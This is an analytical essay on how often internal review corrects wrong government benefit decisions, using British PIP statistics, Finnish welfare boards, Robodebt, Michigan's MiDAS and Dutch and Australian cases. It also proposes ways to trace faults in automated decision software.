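Suppose an agency makes 1,000,000 decisions in a year and 5% of them wrongly go against the person. Of these 50,000 people, 8% ask for a review, which makes 4,000 requests. Reviewers grant 60% of these requests and so correct 2,400 errors. The other 950,000 people received correct decisions. If 1% of them also ask for a review, reviewers get another 9,500 requests and rightly refuse them all.

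The agency can report that it changed 2,400 of 13,500 contested decisions, or about 18%. But it corrected less than 5% of its errors, and 47,600 people still have the wrong decision.

The share of errors that review corrects is the product of two rates:

share of errors corrected = take-up among the people wronged × success rate among those of them who ask

In the example this is 0.08 × 0.60 = 0.048, or 4.8%. The table shows what happens if one number changes and the others stay the same.

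| | Requests | Change rate | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 13,500 | 18% | 2,400 (4.8%) |
| Reviewers find every error | 13,500 | 30% | 4,000 (8%) |
| Take-up among the wronged doubles to 16% | 17,500 | 27% | 4,800 (9.6%) |
| Twice as many unfounded requests | 23,000 | 10% | 2,400 (4.8%) |

Take-up matters most here because it has much more room to rise than the reviewers' accuracy. With take-up unchanged, even perfect reviewers would correct only 8% of the errors, whereas the original reviewers would correct 60% if everyone with a wrong decision asked for a review. In the last row, the change rate falls by almost half, although the reviewers do equally well and the same people get their money. An agency could also raise its change rate by discouraging hopeless requests, without correcting any more errors.

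An agency's review statistics don't contain either term of the formula. To find them, the agency would have to re-examine a random sample of decisions, including uncontested ones, and then check which of the people with wrong decisions had asked for a review. British immigration inspectors did part of this when they sampled refusals that had gone to review. Reviewers had caught 10 of 20 wrong refusals inside the country and, Mullen reports, 20 of 26 overseas. The success rates among the wronged were therefore 50% and 77%, though the samples were very small. The change rates for the same kinds of review in 2015–16 were 8% and 21%.

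### British reconsiderations and appeals

Britain publishes unusually detailed figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. According to *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), a June statistical bulletin from the Department for Work and Pensions, 26% of the reconsiderations completed in the quarter to April changed the award. Over five years, 28% of 1.4 million reconsiderations did so. These figures exclude requests that claimants withdrew, but include disputes about claims that the department refused before any assessment, for example because the claimant had not returned a form.

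A separate series tracks only decisions made after an assessment, through reconsideration to the tribunal. It reports initial decisions on a claim separately from decisions on people who already receive PIP, whose awards the department checks at intervals or when their circumstances change.

| Decisions from January 2021 to December 2025 | Initial claims | Existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 3.6 million | 2.6 million |
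| Requests for reconsideration, as a share of decisions | 20% | 12% |
| Completed reconsiderations that changed the award | 16% | 28% |
| Completed reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals in which the department gave way before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
| Claimants' success rate at tribunal hearings | 65% | 80% |
| Successes at hearings, as a share of all decisions | 3% | 1% |

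The last two rows describe the same hearings. In November 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked what proportion of PIP assessments tribunals overturn, and the minister, Baroness Sherlock, answered 3% (UK Parliament, *Personal Independence Payment*, 2026). Her figure is accurate and covers a slightly later period than the table, but it is easy to misread as an error rate. More than half of the initial decisions in the table gave the claimant an award, and the tribunal did not review decisions that nobody appealed.

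It helps to follow 1,000 initial decisions through the system. About 200 claimants ask for a reconsideration, and about 30 of them get a different award. Some 67 appeal. The department then changes its mind in about 13 cases before the hearing, and the tribunal finds for the claimant in about 30 more. Reconsideration therefore produces less than half of all the changes, even though every case that later succeeds has already been through it. If the later changes also count as errors, reviewers caught at most about four in ten of the errors that came before them, well below the 60% in the invented example. (This is approximate, because the percentages are rounded and someone who won a small increase on review may have won a larger one on appeal.)

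The pattern has hardly changed since the early years of PIP. For initial decisions made from April 2013 to March 2019, Mullen reports that reconsideration changed 15% of awards and claimants won 66% of hearings. The main difference is that 41% of completed reconsiderations of these earlier decisions led to an appeal.

The change rate rose in 2019, after the department began contacting claimants during reconsideration to collect more evidence. For all PIP reconsiderations, it went from 23% in January to 39% in December. Other changes that year may have contributed, but the rise is what one would expect if reviewers had been refusing people for lack of evidence they could have supplied if asked. By mid-2022, the rate was back to about its mid-2018 level.

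According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), the social security tribunal cleared about 20,000 cases at hearings from April to June 2026, and claimants won 60% of them. The success rate was highest for Personal Independence Payment, at 67%, compared with 59% for Disability Living Allowance, 46% for Employment and Support Allowance and 45% for universal credit. The ministry now counts cases withdrawn on the day of the hearing as cleared at a hearing, and it has revised its data only back to 2023, so comparisons with earlier years need care.

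### Finnish welfare boards

The Finnish evidence comes from *Oikaisuvaatimusmenettelystä ja sen tehokkuudesta erityisesti sosiaalihuollossa* (Valkonen, 2015), a master's thesis on internal review in social welfare. At the time, municipal officials decided on social assistance (the last-resort income benefit) and services such as those for disabled people. Someone who disagreed with a decision generally had to ask a municipal board to reconsider it before going to the administrative court.

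The boards seldom changed a decision. In a group of municipalities in Central Finland with about 260,000 inhabitants, they accepted 24 of 596 requests in 2013 (4.0%). Over the five years from 2009, the rate was 6.4%. One municipality, Muurame, considered 51 requests in that time and accepted none. The court accepted, at least in part, 150 of the 426 appeals that followed (35.2%).

The gap had opened recently. In 2004 the boards accepted 10.4% of requests and the court 11.0% of appeals. Valkonen treats frequent success in court as a sign that local practice has drifted from the case law.

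The board figures leave out an earlier stage, in which an official could correct the decision before the board saw it. Jyväskylä, the largest city in the group, received 550 requests in 2012. Officials corrected the decision in 95 cases, and the board accepted 19 of the remaining 455 requests. The change rate was therefore 4.2% for the board alone but almost 21% for the whole procedure. Most municipalities did not supply figures for these early corrections, so their boards' low rates may understate how often review changed decisions.

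But early correction sometimes kept unresolved requests from reaching the board. Valkonen obtained the files of 16 early corrections in the northern city of Rovaniemi. In six, the official had granted only part of what the person asked for, and the request never reached the board. A client in Central Finland got her letter back with a partly corrected decision. When she phoned, the official told her to file a new request if she wanted the board to consider the rest. An authority would probably count her case as a success even though the correction was only partial.

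Valkonen's conclusion that people usually get legal protection only from the court seems too strong for the five years as a whole. Jyväskylä's 1,857 requests made up 69.9% of the total, which implies about 2,660 overall and about 170 acceptances by the boards, slightly more than the court's 150. Officials' own corrections would add to the 170. Her conclusion fits 2012 and 2013 better, when the court accepted more cases than the boards did.

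Valkonen is much more positive about internal review of tax. In the mid-1990s, Finnish courts received well over 10,000 appeals a year about income and wealth tax, but since 2009 they had received fewer than 2,000 a year. She attributes the drop to the development of the review procedure. That is plausible, though the number of appeals does not show how many taxpayers got a correction and how many gave up.

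### No separate figures for automated decisions

Statistics from other countries often count cases without showing who won. The German figure of half a million objections to jobcentre decisions in 2025 counts only requests. In Canada, the Social Security Tribunal's *Caseload statistics from April 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026* list 489 income security appeals concluded in the quarter and 1,069 received, but no outcomes. Where change rates exist, they are not directly comparable, because the British rate covers everything the department does with a request for reconsideration, while the usual Finnish rate covers only the requests that reached a board.

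None of these series separates automated from human first decisions. Officials made all the decisions in Valkonen's study, and the British department says it automates only steps in the process. The figures therefore cannot show whether review corrects automated decisions more or less often than human ones.

A wrong salary or a missing grade is easier to prove than a misjudged disability, so people who contest such an error should succeed more often. But if the reviewer reruns the same program, they may hardly ever succeed. Fewer people may also request review where the decision letter leaves out the figure that would reveal the mistake.

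One episode in the PIP statistics suggests that simple automated refusals may have high change rates on review. DWP refuses a claim automatically if the claimant does not return the main form in time. In 2021, after changes to the time allowed, many people missed the deadline and asked for a reconsideration, and the overall change rate jumped that July. DWP describes the jump as a natural consequence of these refusals. DWP does not say whether an official took part in them, but they followed a fixed rule, and reviewers evidently reversed them more readily than judgements about someone's health.

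An authority could answer the question for its own decisions with little effort. It would need to record in each file whether a computer issued the first decision, and then publish how often people requested a review and how often the review changed the decision, with separate figures for computer-issued and other decisions.

### People who do not ask

The share of decisions that people contest varies widely. Rovaniemi made about 20,000 social assistance decisions a year but received 67 requests for review in the first nine months of 2013, well under 1%. Across all British benefits, Thomas and Tomlinson put the number of reconsiderations at about 300,000 a year, or 2.5% of 12 million decisions. For initial decisions on Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the share is 20%.

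These are shares of all decisions, including those that gave people everything they wanted. If people who were wronged are more likely to complain than everyone else, take-up among them must be higher. For PIP, their take-up is probably far above the 8% in the invented example, because an award can last for years and the claimant has already gone through a long application and an assessment. A family that receives slightly too little social assistance one month may find it easier to apply again the next month than to complain.

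Some people decide against a review for good reasons. British student visa applicants could not make a fresh application while a review was pending, and Mullen notes that the wait regularly deterred them from seeking one. A student who reapplies and gets her visa has had the error corrected, but she does not appear in the review statistics.

In the British department's own survey in 2014–15, claimants described reconsideration as long, complex and prone to error. Several advice organisations told a parliamentary committee that they warned claimants their chances at this stage were minimal. The warning was realistic, and the advisers presumably meant it to prepare people for an appeal, but it may deter those with little energy from starting.

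Low change rates could therefore lead fewer people to request review. Valkonen suspects this happened in Rovaniemi, where people made 93 requests in six months of 1999 but 67 in nine months of 2013, while the board's acceptance rate fell from 7.6% to 4.0%. The suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because the rates are based on just five acceptances in 1999 and two in 2013, and requests may have fallen for other reasons.

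### People who stop after a refusal

Many people who are turned down at internal review do not take their case further. For every 1,000 initial PIP decisions, about 200 claimants request a reconsideration, and about 165 of them see no change. At most 67 of those 165 appeal, which leaves roughly 100 who do not. In Central Finland, only about one in six people turned down by the boards went to court.

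Some of them accept the answer, perhaps because the reviewer explained it well. Others still disagree but are tired of the process, as the advice organisations told the committee. Critics of internal review say one cause is the distress of receiving a second refusal, which they call "therapeutic harm". A Finnish client whose request had taken a long time wondered whether the authority was deliberately slow so that people would tire and give up.

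No British statistic separates people who stop because they are satisfied from those who stop because they are exhausted. If only a fifth of the 100 who stop would have won, that is 20 in every 1,000 decisions, or about 72,000 people over the five years, but if hardly any would have won, few errors go uncorrected when they stop.

### What a high success rate at the tribunal means

Claimants win about two-thirds of PIP hearings. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this rate does not measure how often reviewers were wrong across all cases.

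In a hypothetical example, reviewers at each of two agencies refuse 1,000 requests. At the first, 100 refusals are wrong. Appeals come from 80 of the people wrongly refused and 40 people who have no case, and the tribunal decides every case correctly. At the second, 600 refusals are wrong, but only 200 of the people wrongly refused appeal, along with 100 people who have no case.

| | First agency | Second agency |
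|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 100 | 600 |
| Appeals | 120 | 300 |
| Successful appeals | 80 | 200 |
| Success rate at the tribunal | 67% | 67% |
| Successful appeals as a share of all refusals | 8% | 20% |

The success rate at the tribunal is the same for both agencies, although the second agency's reviewers are six times as likely to refuse wrongly. The last row is more useful because it gives the minimum share of refusals that were wrong. Even if nobody who stopped before the tribunal had a good case, 20% of the second agency's refusals were wrong.

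For initial PIP decisions this minimum is rather high, at roughly a quarter. About 43 of the 165 unchanged decisions later change in the claimant's favour, either at the hearing or because the department concedes before it. The true figure may be a little lower because some appellants had already won something on review. Selection can explain why two-thirds of hearings succeed, but not why a quarter of all unchanged decisions are later changed. In Central Finland, the court's 150 acceptances amount to only about 6% of the requests the boards turned down. The boards may have made many more mistakes than that, but the court figures do not prove it.

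A later change also does not always mean that the reviewer misjudged the evidence she had. Claimants may bring new documents, which is how the British department explains most of its defeats. Thomas and Tomlinson add that a tribunal may view the same evidence differently, that guidance may have changed, and that tribunals make errors too. They also note that people who attend an oral hearing win more often than those whose appeals the tribunal decides on paper. A judge can ask the claimant questions that no reviewer asked, though people with strong cases may also be keener to attend.

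Some evidence suggests that new documents do not explain every changed decision. In its assessment of the 2014 immigration reform, the Home Office attributed about 60% of successful appeals to its own case-working mistakes. In 45% of appeals about existing Personal Independence Payment (PIP) awards, the Department for Work and Pensions changed its decision before the hearing. Sometimes the appeal will have brought new evidence, but no judge had ruled yet, and the department had already had one chance to reach the same result.

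The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. After mandatory reconsideration began, the success rate of benefit appeals rose from about 40% to about 65%. Mullen argues that if reviewers were catching the bad decisions, the rate should have fallen, other things being equal. But the extra step may also have changed who appealed. If it mainly put off people with weak cases, the rate would rise even with competent reviewers. If it put off some people with strong cases as well, the rise would hide the fact that people who were likely to win had given up.

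### Getting more errors to a reviewer

Automatic referral would be the most direct way to address people giving up after a refusal. Mullen recommends that lodging an appeal trigger the review, which would mean nobody had to start again if the review failed. Valkonen proposes a similar but more limited step, in which an official who corrects part of a decision should ask whether the person is satisfied and, if not, send the original request to the board.

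The difficulty is the tribunal's capacity. If every PIP claimant who now stops after reconsideration of an initial decision went on to the tribunal, it would receive about 70,000 more appeals a year. It received 46,000 social security appeals of all kinds from April to June 2026 and had 129,000 open cases, 63% more than a year before. Many of the extra appellants would presumably withdraw or lose. A less demanding version would add a box to the review request for people who want their case to go to the tribunal if the review fails. They would choose before the refusal, while they still had the energy.

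Help with the form could raise both terms of the formula, since more people would ask for a review and they would send better evidence. In Britain, the government's Timms Review of PIP proposed in November 2026 that people should be able to get help with their applications from someone independent, such as a charity, according to Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026). The proposal concerns first applications, and the government has not yet decided on it. The same helper would be well placed to spot mistakes in the decision. For an automated decision, this may be more useful than general advice, because the helper could compare the figures the computer used with the claimant's own papers.

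Reminders would be the cheapest remedy and the easiest to test. An authority could write to a random half of the people it had refused, two weeks before their deadline, and compare the results with the other half. It should count the errors corrected in each group and give little weight to the change rate. If, in the invented example, a reminder raised take-up from 8% to 12% among the people wronged and from 1% to 2% among everyone else, reviewers would correct 3,600 errors, 1,200 more than before. They would also have to read 25,000 requests, almost twice as many, and the change rate would fall from 18% to about 14%.

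## From one corrected case to a corrected system

More requests for review would mean more corrected decisions, but the software would keep making the same mistake until someone fixed it. A reviewer can usually change only one person's result. To get the software changed, she would have to persuade the office that owns it, which has its own budget and priorities.

A reviewer may not know that the program has a fault. Suppose six offices each cancel five debts in a month because a program counted one job twice. The reviewers in each office see five separate mistakes. To recognise a fault in the program, someone would need all 30 files, with the cause recorded the same way in each, but most review statistics record only whether the decision changed. If the duplicate job came from the tax office's data, the people who could delete it may never hear about the reviews.

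### Robodebt

Before 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which ran Centrelink, compared the income that claimants declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. It treated a difference only as a reason to investigate. Officers investigated about 20,000 files a year and asked the employer for details if the claimant could not explain the difference. In July 2023, a royal commission, which is an independent public inquiry, reported on how the government turned this check into Robodebt. The commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a search for budget savings in which hardly anyone asked whether the scheme was legal.

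Under Robodebt, DHS told people to explain the difference online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's figure, a program averaged their income over the period the employer had named, often a whole year, even if they had worked for only part of it. DHS then demanded repayment, often with a 10% penalty. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 letters a week.

Claimants had to disprove debts going back up to five years, although the DHS website had advised them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. DHS deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Many former claimants had moved, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. Replying could do just as much harm, because people who confirmed that the annual figure was right were not warned that the program would then average it.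 By late January 2017, DHS had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online scheme.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefit policy, had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the method of assessing income would stay the same. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one of them by intentionally misleading DSS officers in 2015 while the proposal was being prepared.

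### What Centrelink's reviewers could do

According to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a claimant who disputed a debt had to go through two internal reviews before she could go to the tribunal. Carney, a law professor, had ruled against averaged debts as a tribunal member. DHS first sent the case back to the original decision-maker, which the legislation did not require. It is hard to say who the decision-maker was when a program had calculated the debt. An authorised review officer then reviewed the case.

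The officer could cancel or reduce the debt. This was fairly simple if the claimant had payslips, because the officer could replace the average with the real figures. Without payslips, the officer had to decide whether an average proved anything, and the department held that it could, as a last resort. Whatever the officer decided, she could not reopen other people's debts or stop the program from averaging their incomes.

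Nobody knows how often these officers accepted an average as proof, because DHS had not marked Robodebt cases in its files. Staff had to search by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings just to count the cases that reached the tribunal, and doing the same for internal reviews was not feasible. Carney calculates that only about 400 of 794,000 debts, or one in 2,000, reached the tribunal.

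### Obeying the tribunal one case at a time

Several tribunal members cancelled debts because an average, without other evidence, could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. By law, the head of DSS had to apply government policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions. DHS should have referred the rulings to DSS so that the two departments could consider an appeal. Instead, it carried out the tribunal's order in each case and kept averaging other people's income.

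The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but DHS never appealed. The royal commission concluded that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*.

In August 2018 an outside law firm told DSS in a draft opinion that the legislation did not permit this use of averaging. DSS never asked for a final version. When a claimant called Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, DHS recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to protect the scheme by ending the case before the court could rule on averaging.

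In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged tax data alone. Shortly afterwards the court in a second case, Amato, declared that such data could not establish a debt, and in May 2020 the government agreed to undo the old debts. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled what others still owed. Refunds and cancellations together probably came to A$1.751 billion, as Carney reports. The commission's overview can be read as giving that figure for cancellations alone, but then Carney's total of A$2.4 billion after a further settlement would be too low. The Federal Court approved that settlement, which included another A$475 million in compensation, in June 2026.

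### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency had already made a similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its computer system MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. One of its methods spread a quarter's earnings evenly over the weeks in that quarter. MiDAS sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked because they had stopped claiming. If someone did not answer within ten days, the system could treat their silence as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

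The agency later re-examined these fraud findings. About 85% of the 40,195 that the system had made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken some part. Human involvement seems to have reduced errors, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

People had 30 days to protest to the agency. Those who first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refunds had probably missed the deadline. Grant Bauserman, who later led a class action, protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refunds in 2015 before it withdrew the finding. The agency re-examined the findings as a group only after people sued it.

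### When the wrong figure belongs to another authority

Robodebt used the tax office's figures for a purpose they did not suit. In the Netherlands, a figure can pass through several authorities, each using it to make a decision. Marlies van Eck, a Dutch lawyer whose doctoral thesis covers these "chain decisions", gives income tax as an example in *No Taxation Without Automation* (van Eck, 2019). Once the tax administration has automatically assessed someone's income, the result has official status and goes into a national register. Other authorities then use it in their own decisions.

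Suppose an employer reports the same job twice, so a tenant's registered income is too high and a benefits office automatically cuts her rent allowance. She objects, but the reviewer finds that the program calculated the allowance correctly from the registered income. To correct that income, she would have had to object to her tax assessment within six weeks, perhaps months before she learned from the allowance letter that the figure mattered. If she does get the assessment changed, she may still have to seek correction of every other decision that relied on it.

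The Dutch duty to report doubts about an entry in the population register is a partial remedy, because the report can reach someone able to correct the entry. In the PONT Data&Privacy interview *Every automated decision system should have a Kafka button* (2021), van Eck proposed such a button. It would be much more useful if pressing it also alerted the authority that supplied the data.

Radboud Recharge's *How rigid algorithms will soon trouble the government* connects van Eck's warnings about linked systems with the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. Parents received this benefit in advance and later had to show that they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. For years, the tax administration's benefits office demanded the entire benefit back if a parent had paid slightly too little or lacked some paperwork. The debts could run to tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State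 accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Reviewers who followed it had to reject objections from parents who had paid nearly everything, which made the demands look correct.

Parents' objections could not reveal how the office chose whom to check, because they responded to repayment letters about receipts. The office selected applications with a machine-learning model, and for some years one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In one operation, the office stopped payments to more than 200 families because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud, but to each parent the case looked like a dispute about her own papers. The pattern emerged only when a lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament looked at many cases together. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry described the affair as an unprecedented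 injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

### A new law and an old program

Another automated system failed in Australia while the royal commission was still at work. Jobseekers there can lose their benefit if they repeatedly fail to complete required tasks, such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, officials had to cancel the benefit after a third serious failure if the person had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate. But nobody changed the software, which still cancelled the benefit as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

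The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found these cancellations unlawful. There were 985 cancellations, affecting 964 people, before the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) paused them in July 2024. Each person lost at least four weeks of a benefit that was already below the poverty line.

An official had spoken to the jobseeker and considered her excuse, so the decisions could easily look like human ones. An internal reviewer who checked only the excuse would have missed the fault. The jobseeker could not have found it in the standard letter either, which stated only that she had no reasonable excuse.

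DEWR's policy staff thought the lawyers drafting the change understood the automated process, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. Services Australia, which had taken over from DHS and carried out the cancellations, asked what removing "must" would mean. It raised no further concerns after DEWR replied that nothing would change in practice. DEWR tested the software against its business rules, but the Ombudsman could not establish that DEWR also tested it against the legislation.

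Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. DEWR then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations, even though it had received draft legal advice in March 2024. The Ombudsman concluded that DEWR had left jobseekers to bear the risk in the meantime.

DEWR later reviewed all the cancellations without waiting for people to ask. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received about A$873,000, an average of roughly A$1,445 each. In *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman still considered the process unfair because people had to make a further claim for losses such as penalties on missed payments, with evidence that could be three years old.

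In the same investigation, the Ombudsman could not tell how DEWR used the rejection rate for reports from private employment services. These services report jobseekers' failures, and Services Australia checks the serious ones before imposing a penalty. It rejected 27% of the 18,170 reports it investigated between April 2022 and July 2024. These were routine checks, so the figure does not show how often reviews that people requested changed a decision. But it was high enough to justify asking which services were making the mistakes. DEWR also had no reliable data on how many of the services' decisions jobseekers had challenged, or on how their complaints had ended.

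### What Australia has changed since

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear route to review and with business rules and algorithms made public. It also recommended a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, but refused to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so details of a future scheme could stay hidden in the same way.

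The clearest legal change came in 2024, when Parliament replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. Its president can refer a systemic problem to a minister, a department or the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that the government revived. Carney explains that a department has three months to report what it has done, and that the outcome must be public. The law does not guarantee that the department will solve the problem.

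The tribunal made its first referral in December 2024, about another unlawful method of assigning earnings to benefit fortnights. The Council declined to hold an inquiry. DSS had already suspended recovery of the affected debts after an earlier ruling, so that ruling and the publicity may have mattered more than the new procedure. Carney thinks the reforms are necessary but quite insufficient, because so few wrong decisions reach the tribunal.

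There is still no general framework for automation. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ended in January 2025. The Attorney-General is now leading work on rules for federal agencies, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority to make decisions under legislation. This should make it harder to introduce automation without asking parliament, but it doesn't help people who have received a wrong decision.

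In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to put the commission's two main recommendations on automation into law (The Medical Republic, *No more Robodebt*, 2026). Under the bill, people would be told when a computer had determined an outcome, and humans could override it. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

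From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also describe the kinds of decisions that computer programs make and the personal information the programs use (techpartner.news' *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026)). Carney points out that these descriptions may reveal that a program exists, but not how it works.

### Carrying a finding back to the program

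The cheapest improvement would be to record the reason whenever a review changes a decision. When closing a case, the reviewer would choose from a short list of causes, such as wrong data, a wrong rule in the program or a different judgement of the evidence. The record would also include the data source and the program version.

In a Robodebt case, a reviewer might well have chosen "new evidence" from the list because the claimant had sent payslips, and the fault would have looked like the claimant's delay. Reviewers should therefore also record on the form whether the program had enough evidence for its original result. The royal commission recommended systems for identifying important tribunal rulings, but these would miss the far larger number of cases that end in internal review. DEWR has recorded the outcomes of complaints since March 2025. According to research that Carney cites, ways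 of feeding individual corrections back into the system are "virtually non-existent" in Britain.

An authority could also decide in advance how many corrections with the same cause will halt the program. It should count corrections by cause and ignore the overall change rate, which unfounded requests can push down. The threshold also needs to be reached quickly. At Robodebt's rate of 20,000 letters a week, a threshold that took three months to reach would have stopped the program after about 260,000 letters. A low threshold will sometimes halt a sound program because of a few coincidences, but the authority can limit the disruption by suspending only refusals and debt collection while it investigates. Australia's tribunal reforms contain no such automatic stop. In the jobseeker case, DEWR had discretion over whether to pause, which is why the decision could take ten months.

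Once the authority has found a fault, it can search its records for everyone in the same circumstances whose case went through the same version of the program, and correct their decisions without waiting for requests. Australia did this for Robodebt, but only after losing the legal argument. British law partly prevents such corrections. Under section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998, when a court or the Upper Tribunal finds that the department has misread the law, other claimants generally benefit only from the date of that ruling. People who did not challenge their own decisions in time can therefore lose money for the period before the ruling, even though the department was wrong then too.

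Reviews cannot reveal a fault that nobody contests, so the authority also needs to check a random sample of unchallenged decisions. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The checker still has to recognise the fault, which in an averaging case means getting payslips and comparing the result with the statute. Section 88(5) of Germany's Fiscal Code requires the tax authorities' risk-management systems to select enough cases at random for officials to examine fully. The authorities may keep the details secret to prevent evasion, so outsiders cannot easily judge how many faults the samples have uncovered.

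A duty to publish would make all of this harder to ignore. Australia's public tribunal referrals are a start, but its experience with jobseekers suggests that a duty without a deadline achieves little. In 2022 parliament required the head of DEWR to issue protections for people using digital employment services, covering fairness, transparency and freedom from bias. More than three years later, the Ombudsman found that they still did not exist.

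### Leaving repair to auditors and courts

Some would object that repairing the system is not a reviewer's job. Reviewers have a queue of people waiting for money, and the cases they see are an unrepresentative sample. An auditor can examine the code and the whole database, and a court can order the authority to stop. The royal commission's proposal for an audit body reflects the same division of labour, and it makes sense to leave diagnosing the system's faults to people with the time and skill for it.

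But auditors and courts missed Robodebt for years. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the program's business rules accurately reflected the legislation and calculated debts accurately from the available information. DHS had contributed heavily to the report, and ministers then cited it as proof that the scheme was lawful. In the later jobseeker case, both agencies' quality checks missed the fault. The Ombudsman investigated it thoroughly, but only after DEWR had disclosed it.

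Courts can rule on an automated system only if someone has the money or legal help to sue and the authority doesn't settle first. Carney adds that the courts stopped Robodebt on a point of law. If a future program made a factual or mathematical error without breaking a clear legal rule, there might be no similar case to bring.

Reviewers can supply early evidence from people who know that a figure is wrong, which auditors and courts often lack. Reviewers don't need to understand the code to do this. If DHS had counted how many averaged debts its reviewers cancelled after seeing payslips, an auditor would have had a reason to question the business rules in 2017. The count would have had to go to someone outside DHS with the power to suspend the program, because DHS already knew about the tribunal's rulings and continued the program anyway.
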